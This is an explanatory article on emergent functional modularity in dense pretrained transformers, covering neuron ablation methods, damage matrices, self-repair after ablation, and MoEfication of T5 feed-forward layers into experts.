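# Emergent functional modularity in dense pretrained transformers

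## Neurons, experts and what would count as a module

Functional modularity is the division of a system into parts that each do a distinct job. Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called a vector and pass it through a stack of blocks. A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token. Pretraining adjusts all the parameters together on a large body of text, and no engineer assigns any of them to a particular language, skill or fact. Researchers studying trained models nevertheless report groups of neurons that seem specialised. They call this modularity emergent because it arises in training without anyone designing it. How much the finding matters depends on whether the same groups turn up again under different conditions and whether an experimenter can remove one without damaging everything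 else.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Each transformer block has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector on its own. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and most of the search for modules has taken place in them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write such a layer, leaving out constant offsets, as a sum:

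$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector and $n$ is the number of neurons. Neuron $i$ has an input vector $w_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. The dot product $w_i\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points in the direction of $w_i$, and the function $\sigma$ converts this to the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each $v_i$ by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. Neurons in the same layer don't affect each other's activations.

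In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most ReLU neurons output zero most of the time. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons in a fine-tuned T5-Large, a 700-million-parameter model with ReLU neurons.

Current models mostly use gated units instead. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer defined the variant known as SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two input vectors, a gate $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$, and multiplies the two results:

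$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), and *Prox* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted gated design. SiLU is similar in shape to ReLU, but at $z=-2$ ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives about −0.24. SwiGLU multiplies the SiLU output by a second factor, which can enlarge this small value or flip its sign. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes modern models as having many activations near zero but none exactly zero. Which neurons count as "active" in such a model therefore depends on a threshold that the researcher picks.

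Model builders gave up ReLU's zero activations to gain accuracy. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with SiLU and ReLU, which reached losses of 2.122 and 2.161 respectively on held-out text (lower is better). They think this may be because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes no gradient, so its weights stop learning. Some recent models are exceptions. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU.

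### Experts, routers and the order of neurons

Some models do have a division of labour in the design. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one large feed-forward network with several small ones, the experts, and adds a router. The router is a small function that computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $p_j$:

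$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{j\in S(x)}p_j(x)\,E_j(x)$$

where $S(x)$ is the set of experts that run for this token. The Switch Transformer, an MoE model that appears in several modularity studies, runs a single expert per MoE layer. An expert outside $S(x)$ cannot affect the output for that token, so some separation comes with the architecture. What each expert ends up doing is left to training.

A dense layer's output is a sum of terms from its neurons, so anyone can group the neurons and call each group an expert. If every group runs with weight one, the output is identical to the original. MoEfication starts from this identity and adds a router that skips some of the groups. The grouping alone is therefore no evidence of structure in the model. A T5-Large layer has 4,096 neurons, and the number of ways to divide them into 128 equal groups of 32 has more than 8,000 digits. A clustering algorithm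 will return one of these partitions whether or not the layer has any meaningful structure.

Nor does the order of the neurons carry information. Let $W_1$ hold the input vectors as columns, $W_2$ the output vectors as rows, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which only shuffles. Then, with $x$ as a row vector,

$$\sigma(xW_1)W_2=\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{T}W_2$$

In a gated layer, the same shuffle has to apply to the gate and up weights together. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) accounts for this when it merges layers. Neuron 17 is thus no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 3,000, and a neuron at position 17 after one training run might have its counterpart at position 3,000 after another. The popular analogy with brain regions is weakest here, because a module in a feed-forward layer is a set of neurons with no location within the layer. Comparing modules between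 two models therefore requires matching up their neurons first.

### Four claims that people run together

A paper that reports modules may be making any of four claims, often more than one at a time:

- Co-activation: the neurons in the group fire on the same inputs.
- Selectivity: they fire more on one kind of input than on others. Zhang and colleagues, for example, score a neuron by how well its activation alone distinguishes sentences that use a word in one sense from sentences that use it in another.
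- Causal separability: removing the group harms one function far more than it harms others, and far more than removing equally many random neurons does. Only an intervention on the network, with suitable controls, can establish this.
- Stability: the same neurons come back when the text sample, the threshold, the checkpoint or the training run changes.

Co-activation and selectivity describe what activates the neurons, but not how the neurons affect the rest of the network. A very small example shows the difference.

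In a toy example, a model classifies tokens as French or English using a layer of four ReLU neurons, A, B, C and D. Every French token arrives as the vector (1, 0) and every English token as (0, 1). A and B have the input vector (1, 0), so both activate at strength 1 on French and output 0 on English. C and D have the input vector (0, 1), so they activate only on English, also at strength 1. Each neuron's output vector is a single number, −1 for A and B and +1 for C and D. A later layer sums the four neurons' contributions and outputs "English" if the total exceeds 1 and "French" otherwise. The total is −2 for French tokens and +2 for English tokens, so the model classifies every token correctly.

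| Neurons removed | Accuracy lost on French | Accuracy lost on English |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 points | 0 points |
| C and D | 0 points | 100 points |

Removing A and B raises the French total from −2 to 0, which is still below the threshold, so the answer stays the same. Removing C and D lowers the English total to 0, and the model labels every English token as French. The two pairs are equivalent by any measure of activation, with perfect co-activation and perfect selectivity, but the model depends only on C and D because of what the later layer does with the sum.

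Separability can also fail because the same components serve several functions. If later layers also used the output of C and D for spelling and arithmetic, removing the pair would damage those functions too. The table above would not show this because it has no columns for spelling or arithmetic.

Trained networks show a similar gap. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons within a layer in eight ways. Four measures were "upstream", such as how strongly two activations vary together across inputs, and four were "downstream", such as the second derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial h_i\partial h_j$ of the loss $L$, which captures how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activation. They then clustered the neurons separately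 under each measure. The upstream measures mostly produced similar clusters, and so did the downstream ones, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream clusters. This difference already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

Lange and colleagues were also surprised by the effect of dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. They had expected it to spread functions out and lower the modularity score, but it raised the score more than any other technique they tried, because neurons turned into near-copies of one another. Copies cluster well because they fire together, but they are redundant and don't divide the labour. The networks were tiny, and the paper concedes that their task may have no modular solution, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language models. Even so, a high clustering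 score in a language model could also reflect redundancy.

Neurons may also be the wrong units to group, because many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things such as legal prose and the names of rivers. Zhang and colleagues found related evidence in pretrained models, where the neurons that best identified true factual statements overlapped with those that best predicted the labels of language tasks more than they did in randomly initialised models. A common explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to one another fit into the plane of two neurons. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. But because each feature is spread over many neurons, which each carry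 pieces of many features, a boundary drawn between neurons may split all of the features. To recover them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps the number in use small. If those directions match the features that the model uses, they would be better units for a module than neurons are. Neurons still have a practical advantage, because the activation function acts on them one at a time, so an experimenter can remove one, or a program can skip it, without training another network first.

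### Earlier work on ordinary networks

The question of emergent modules was already open for image classifiers and small networks before anyone put it to large language models. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked only at the weights. They treated the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and searched for a partition into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with a low normalised cut:

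$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links that leave a group, and the denominator is the total link strength of all its neurons. With the 12 groups they used, the value cannot exceed 12, and their untrained fully connected networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Uneven weights alone can lower the score, so they compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within every layer. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, were mostly not more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training included both dropout and pruning of small weights. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Pruned Neural Networks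 are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Strong connections within a cluster of neurons aren't enough to establish what it does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore removed such clusters from image classifiers, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters were important for accuracy, but on average, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group in only 7 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. They also checked whether the damage fell on particular classes of image, the study's closest thing to a test of separability. In all 20 combinations, the damage from removing clusters was on average spread more evenly across classes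 than the damage from removing random groups, so there was hardly any sign that the clusters belonged to particular classes.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, thought that clustering neurons was the wrong approach. On their view, a neuron may only carry signals for several functions, while the weights do the computing. They froze a trained network, chose a function, and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, pushing it to delete any weight the function didn't need. Inverting the mask deletes the function's own weights and keeps the others. One network had to perform two separate additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. In the recurrent version, deleting the weights for the first addition cut accuracy on that addition from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%.

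Csordás and colleagues also found class-specific parts in CIFAR-10 classifiers. When they removed the weights that only one class required, accuracy on that class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. The apparent contradiction with Hod and colleagues may reflect a difference in method. Hod and colleagues grouped neurons by their connections or activations and then tested what the groups did, whereas Csordás and colleagues chose a function first and searched for its weights. Starting from the function makes a search more likely to find something, but also more open to the objection that the optimisation selected a set of weights that doesn't work as a unit in the intact network. Inverting the mask only partly answers that objection.

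In the two-addition experiment, the network learned the same operation twice, in almost entirely separate weights, even though both additions used numbers from the same range. Whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were located than on whether the operation was the same. If pretrained transformers behave similarly, a group of neurons that handles arithmetic in one setting may be only one of several that do, and a researcher could remove it and find the model's arithmetic largely intact.

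## How to test whether a group of neurons can be separated from the rest

With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, a search will always turn up some that look specialised. It therefore makes sense to fix the test before looking for any groups. The test has five steps:

1. Choose candidate groups on one set of texts, and make all later measurements on other texts.
2. Ablate one group at a time: replace its neurons' activations with some other value while the model runs, and record how far performance falls.
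3. Do the same with random groups of equally many neurons.
4. Record the damage to every function under study, including those with no apparent connection to the group, in a damage matrix.
5. Keep the group and ablate the other neurons in the same layers, to find out whether the group is sufficient as well as necessary.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, carried out the first four steps on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each task, they selected neurons using 1,000 examples and measured the damage on 200 others. Using separate examples guards against selecting neurons that matter only for particular prompts, but if every addition prompt ends in an equals sign, neurons that only detect the equals sign will still pass the test.

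### Attribution as a shortlist

Each of these models has between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons, and testing them one by one would take a separate run of the model for every neuron and prompt. Attribution is a cheap way to draw up a shortlist. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a prompt and $h_i$ the activation of neuron $i$. If an experimenter replaces $h_i$ with some value $r_i$, the loss changes by approximately

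$$L(r_i)-L(h_i)\approx(r_i-h_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial h_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation $h_i$, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. If the replacement value $r_i$ is zero, the estimated change in loss is $-h_i \, \partial L/\partial h_i$. Alternatively, $r_i$ can be the neuron's activation on a paired prompt that differs in one detail and has a different answer. The estimate is then $(r_i - h_i) \, \partial L/\partial h_i$.

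In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) checked the first kind of score on Llama-3.1-8B. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included between 61% and 93% of the arithmetic neurons that other researchers had already identified there, depending on the type of question. Shilov and colleagues also built groups from several scores and counted the held-out prompts on which at least one group passed their causal tests. The share was 9.9% for activation times gradient, 6.3% for the gradient alone and 2.7% for the activation alone, which suggests that how strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to how much it matters.

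Even a good gradient-based attribution score can't replace the ablation, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and an ablation is a large one. Suppose a later layer computes $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$ and both neurons have an activation of 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect on the output and both attributions are zero. Removing one neuron also leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, which the attributions don't predict.

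Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points on the path from the original activations to the replacements, would fix this example. The gradient is 1 for half the path, so each neuron would get a score of 0.5. But the refined methods disagree in practice. Li and Subramani compared a version of integrated gradients with relevance patching, which propagates credit backwards through the network by a different rule. Of the neurons that either method selected for the same task, both methods selected only 16%. For whole components (feed-forward layers and the attention heads that run in parallel within each attention layer), the overlap was 23%, less than the 56% overlap between the components that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks.

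### What to put in place of an activation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

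To estimate the share of each, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. If another value that is independent of the input does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as the component's average output, and 18% as much as its output on another random prompt. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

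Zero is a reasonable value for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero most of the time anyway. It misleads when a neuron's activation is normally far from zero. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this precise by placing all replacement values on one scale. Take a neuron with activation $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matching false one. Replacing $a$ with the value $v$ gives a dose of

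$$\lambda=\frac{2v-a-a'}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements by putting the neuron midway between its two values, and −1 sets it to its value on the false statement. If the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −3. This inserts the opposite signal at three times its natural strength instead of removing the signal. In gated layers, activations can also be negative, and researchers have had to use negative values to switch off some language neurons.

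A mean avoids such extremes, but its effect depends on the texts used to compute it. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on all French text and 0 on everything else. Its mean over French text is 1, so replacing its activation with that mean changes nothing on French prompts, and the neuron looks irrelevant to French. Li and Janson's least damaging constant would have the same defect if fitted on French alone. Anyone testing for language neurons therefore needs reference text in other languages too.

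Counterfactual replacement swaps an activation for the one from a paired prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. It usually makes the smallest and most natural change, and Li and Janson treat it as the best of the older methods where suitable pairs exist. Zero ablation's ranking of components agreed with it least, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Counterfactual replacement leaves in place whatever the two prompts share, so if both are in English and both call for a name, neurons that recognise English or signal that a name should follow will seem to do nothing. It's also hard to construct a pair for a function as broad as knowing Spanish, because a translation changes nearly every token.

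No method keeps the model entirely within its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. According to work reviewed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), estimates include more of the interactions with other components as the replacement value moves further from the original. A practical response is to repeat the test with a second replacement value. Li and Subramani did this, and their conclusions from zero ablation also held under mean ablation.

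### The damage matrix and its random control

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter selects one group of neurons for French and another for arithmetic, then ablates each group in two models. The entries are increases in loss, so a higher number means more damage.

| Neurons removed | Model 1: French | Model 1: arithmetic | Model 2: French | Model 2: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
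| French group | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic group | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Ablating the French group damages French as much in model 1 as in model 2, and far more than ablating the random group does, so the French group is necessary for French in both models. To see whether it is also separable, we can subtract the random group's damage from the entries above it, then divide the mean of the diagonal entries (each group's damage to its own function) by the mean of the off-diagonal entries (each group's damage to the other function). In model 1, the diagonal entries both become 1.2, and the off-diagonal entries become 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05. The ratio is 1.1, so both groups are important to both functions. In model 2, the diagonal mean is 1.1 and the off-diagonal mean is 0.1, which gives a ratio of 11, as expected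 if the groups are separable.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, use this calculation on real models. The damage from ablating group $g$ to function $f$ is

$$\Delta_{g\to f}=\mathrm{NLL}_f(\text{without }g)-\mathrm{NLL}_f(\text{without a random group})$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually come next, in units called nats. The ratio has a flaw that their results expose. It divides by a number that approaches zero just when the groups separate well. In the invented model 2, a random group that happened to do 0.05 more damage to each function would raise the ratio from 11 to 21. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios from 37 to above 500 for groups selected for three languages and for code, but the off-diagonal means in their three models were −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 nats. Two of these are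 negative, and the figure of 37 comes out only if one ignores the minus sign. The diagonal means, between 1.82 and 3.37 nats, show the separation more reliably when read next to the off-diagonal ones.

Li and Subramani avoid the division by subtracting. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own group, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the other tasks' groups. For groups of whole components, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with relevance patching, even though removing these groups mostly did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type. These whole-component groups were a real instance of model 1. When the groups consisted of individual neurons, removing a task's own group damaged it far more than removing other tasks' groups did. The choice of unit may explain much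 of this difference, since the same few feed-forward layers turned up in the groups for nearly every task and a whole layer contains thousands of neurons.

The random control is easy to neglect and can overturn a result. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) scores neuron groups in Llama 2 7B from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the damage is large and falls mainly on the target language. Groups selected by how often their neurons activate in English, Chinese or Vietnamese scored between 0.00 and 0.03, while random groups of the same size scored between 0.06 and 0.15. For Chinese, the random group also scored higher than the group chosen by *CRANE*'s own method, 0.15 to 0.08.

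One random group isn't enough as a control, because the effect of ablating it is noisy. Armstrong and colleagues drew a single random group for each experiment. When they ablated it in their smallest model, accuracy on 150 school mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 36.0%, presumably by chance. Ablating the code group lowered accuracy to 18.7%, which is 12 points below the intact model but 17.3 points below the random control. They report the 17.3-point difference and call it conservative, although the control's gain in accuracy made it larger. Repeated draws, like those in Hod and colleagues' study of image classifiers, would have shown how much of the difference was noise.

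### Keeping the group and removing its neighbours

A necessary group may still need help from other neurons in its layers. Sufficiency tests check this by keeping the group and removing the others. Shilov and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention, using the KL divergence $D$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Write $p$ for the intact model's distribution, $C$ for the group and $S$ for a set of layers that the group occupies. On a given prompt, the group has to meet three conditions:

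- Necessity: $D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{without }C})\ge 0.7$, where the experimenters zero only the group's neurons in $S$.
- Sufficiency: $D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{only }C\text{ in }S})\le 0.2$, where they zero the other feed-forward neurons in $S$.
- Layer necessity: $D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{without }S})\ge 0.7$, where they zero the group and the other feed-forward neurons in $S$ together.

Without the third condition, any group, even an empty one, could pass the sufficiency test in layers that don't matter for the prompt. The second and third interventions leave a few generally important neurons switched on, and attention and all the other layers keep working throughout. "Sufficient" therefore means that the model can do without most of the other feed-forward neurons in these layers on this prompt, not that the group performs the function alone.

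The replacement value matters even more here because the experimenter replaces nearly all the neurons in several layers rather than a few neurons. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zero ablation can therefore make a group look more necessary and less sufficient than it is.

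The damage matrix is still needed, because a group that passes all three tests on its own prompts could be just as important on other prompts.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablating part of a language model often changes how the rest of the network behaves, which violates an assumption of the test. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the predicted token's score, from its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect. They had expected it to lower the score by at least that much, since it might also break something downstream. When they removed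 an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Other researchers had attributed this kind of self-repair to dropout, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between tokens, sometimes exceeding the loss. They identified two causes. The first is that, before making its prediction, the model divides the sum of all its layers' outputs by a number proportional to the size of that sum. Ablation tends to shrink the sum, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining outputs become larger. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Replacing a head's output with zeros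 changed the size of the sum more than other ablation methods did, and for one head it could even raise the score of the correct token.

The second cause is a set of later neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds with −0.7, removing the head also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this, through opposition that was present before the ablation. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons and measured the response of 81 downstream units, many of them neurons. Of these units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention,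 whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should respond suddenly. Of those 68, 52 opposed the effect of the verdict neurons.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the compensating parts as dormant backups. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, three attention heads help copy the correct name to the output. Removing them reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing both sets together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. Compensation may involve both backups becoming active and existing suppression weakening. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the backup response in Pythia-410M grew as the experimenters removed ten heads one by one, while the existing suppression faded almost to nothing.

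On either account, little damage doesn't prove that a group is unimportant. Compensation could also create false evidence of separability. Suppose a group contributes equally to French and arithmetic, but later layers can compensate only for the loss in arithmetic. The group would then look specific to French in the damage matrix.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the group under study. A backup's effect grows once the group is removed. When they ranked heads by this growth, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model alone. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, so better attribution there wouldn't have solved the problem. After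 identifying the backups, an experimenter can ablate them together with the group and fill in the matrix again. Most of this evidence comes from attention, and it's unclear how strongly later layers compensate for the loss of a few hundred feed-forward neurons.

### Redundancy, always-active neurons and units of damage

Ablating one neuron can understate its importance when other neurons are redundant with it, even if no later layer responds to the loss, as in the example with the capped sum. Shilov and colleagues link a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to the word "an". The group still works without any one of them, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed all six. Redundancy is therefore a reason to ablate whole groups, and then subsets of different sizes to see how many neurons the model can do without.

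Neurons that are strongly active on almost every input create the opposite problem. If a candidate group includes them, removing them with the group adds damage to every column of the matrix and pulls the ratio towards 1. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation. Shilov and colleagues leave out of their groups 17 neurons that were among the most important in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and keep these neurons on in their sufficiency tests.

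Such neurons also distort a purely random control. If they make up one neuron in a thousand, a random group of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time, whereas attribution may well select several. The candidate group then beats the control for reasons unrelated to its supposed function. Shilov and colleagues also ran a stricter control that swaps neurons between groups within each layer. The groups keep their sizes and layers, and every neuron appears as often as before. These shuffled groups passed the causal tests on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

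The size of an effect also depends on the measure. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.5, accuracy doesn't change, but the negative log-likelihood rises by 0.59 nats. If the probability falls from 0.35 to 0.32 while a wrong answer rises from 0.33 to 0.34, the model gets the question wrong, but the negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.09 nats. Accuracy also has a floor. Le and Li's intact model scored 34.7% on a Chinese test with four options per question, so an ablation that reduced it to guessing would have lowered its score by only about ten points. Log-likelihood has no such floor, and the largest entry in Armstrong and colleagues' matrices is 8.58 nats.

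They measured damage to languages in log-likelihood and damage to school subjects in accuracy. This difference may partly explain why their ratios were above 500 for languages in one model but at most 2.4 for subjects. Entries within a column can be compared directly because they all measure damage to the same function. Testing separability also requires comparing entries along a row, which measure damage to different functions. For that, the experimenter should use one measure throughout and state each loss as a share of the most that the function could lose.

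## Splitting a trained feed-forward layer into experts

MoEfication converts the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into mixtures of experts without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues designed it to reduce the computation needed to run a model and to find out whether a dense layer already contains functional parts. If the few ReLU neurons that fire on an input belong to a handful of groups, the model can run only those groups with little loss in performance. The method searches for groups one layer at a time and uses no labels for languages, subjects or facts.

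### The conversion step by step

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune a ReLU model on one task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then run the training examples through the model, record the activations, and compute a co-activation weight for each pair of neurons in a layer:

$$c(n,m)=\sum_{x}a_n(x)\,a_m(x)$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on the token vector $x$, and the sum runs over all recorded vectors. A vector adds to the weight only if both neurons fire on it, because otherwise one of the factors is zero. Strength counts for more than frequency, since two neurons that both fire at strength 10 on one token add 100 to the weight, as much as if they both fired at strength 1 on 100 tokens. The formula doesn't correct for how active a neuron is overall, so a neuron that fires strongly on everything has high-weight links to much of the layer.

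Take a layer of four ReLU neurons with the input vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Three recorded tokens produce these activations:

| Token vector | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 3 fire together on the first and third tokens, so the weight between them is 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 14. The weight is 8 for neurons 2 and 4, 3 for neurons 2 and 3, 2 for neurons 1 and 2, and zero for the other two pairs. The next step is to treat the neurons as nodes of a graph, with the weights as link strengths, and look for equal-sized groups with as little total weight as possible on the links between them. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 cuts links with a total weight of 5, while the other two possible divisions into pairs cut 24 and 25.

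There are far too many ways to partition a T5-Large layer to compare them all, so Zhang and colleagues use a standard graph-partitioning algorithm. It merges strongly linked neurons into super-neurons, splits this smaller graph in two, and swaps members between the halves as long as that lowers the total weight of the links between them. It keeps halving the groups until it has the required number (seven rounds in total for 128 groups). It then expands the super-neurons back into neurons and makes more swaps.

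Each group has 32 neurons, which is a compromise. Smaller groups would give the router more groups to score, while larger ones would mean computing more silent neurons along with the active ones. At this size, the T5 models have between 64 and 512 groups per layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried forming groups without recorded activations. Neurons with similar input vectors should fire on similar inputs, so they clustered the input vectors with balanced k-means. This algorithm assigns the same number of vectors to each of $k$ centres so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, then moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats. In the example, the four input vectors lie on a line in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, so balanced k-means finds the same two pairs.

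The program then reorders the neurons so that those in each group are next to each other, here in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. This reordering doesn't change the output.

Suppose a new token's input is (3, 1) and each neuron's output vector is the number 1. The activations are 3, 1, 5 and 0, so the full layer outputs 9. The activations of neurons 1 and 3 sum to 8, and those of neurons 2 and 4 sum to 1. Running only the first group therefore gives 8 with half the computation. If the program had instead split the layer in its original order, into neurons 1 and 2 and neurons 3 and 4, the groups would have given 4 and 5.

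Computing these sums requires every neuron's activation, which is about half of the layer's computation. In practice, a router predicts the sums from the token's vector, using a small network with one hidden layer of tanh units and one output per group. Zhang and colleagues trained a router for each layer on nearly 500,000 token vectors, which took several minutes per layer on one GPU. For T5-Large on film reviews, the routers picked the right groups with about 80% accuracy in the encoder, which reads the input, and 70% in the decoder, which writes the answer.

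A weakness of this score is that it ignores the output vectors. If neuron 2's output were 10 instead of 1 in the example, the full layer would output 18, and skipping neuron 2 would lose more than half of that, even though its group would still have the lower sum. In *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) instead train the router to predict the length of each group's output vector. Because some tokens activate many more neurons than others, they also let the number of groups vary by token, running every group whose predicted length is at least a set fraction of the largest. They compared the two methods on Gemma-2B, after replacing its activation function with ReLU and fine-tuning it. With half the computation, their method kept 94% of the model's accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, and MoEfication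 kept 75%.

### What T5 could leave out

Zhang and colleagues obtained the original results in 2021 on T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Their three main tests were classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), and answering reading-comprehension questions from school exams (RACE). The converted models used 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters on each token and kept over 95% of their original performance.

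Larger models could skip a larger share of their neurons. The 3-billion-parameter model kept nearly 98% of its accuracy on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, while the 60-million-parameter model needed 30% to 40% to do the same. Consistent with this, an average input of pretraining text activated 4.2% of the neurons in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest, compared with around 50% in an untrained model. The difference seems to come from size rather than skill, because a small T5 that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate T5-Large was about as sparse as an ordinary small T5.

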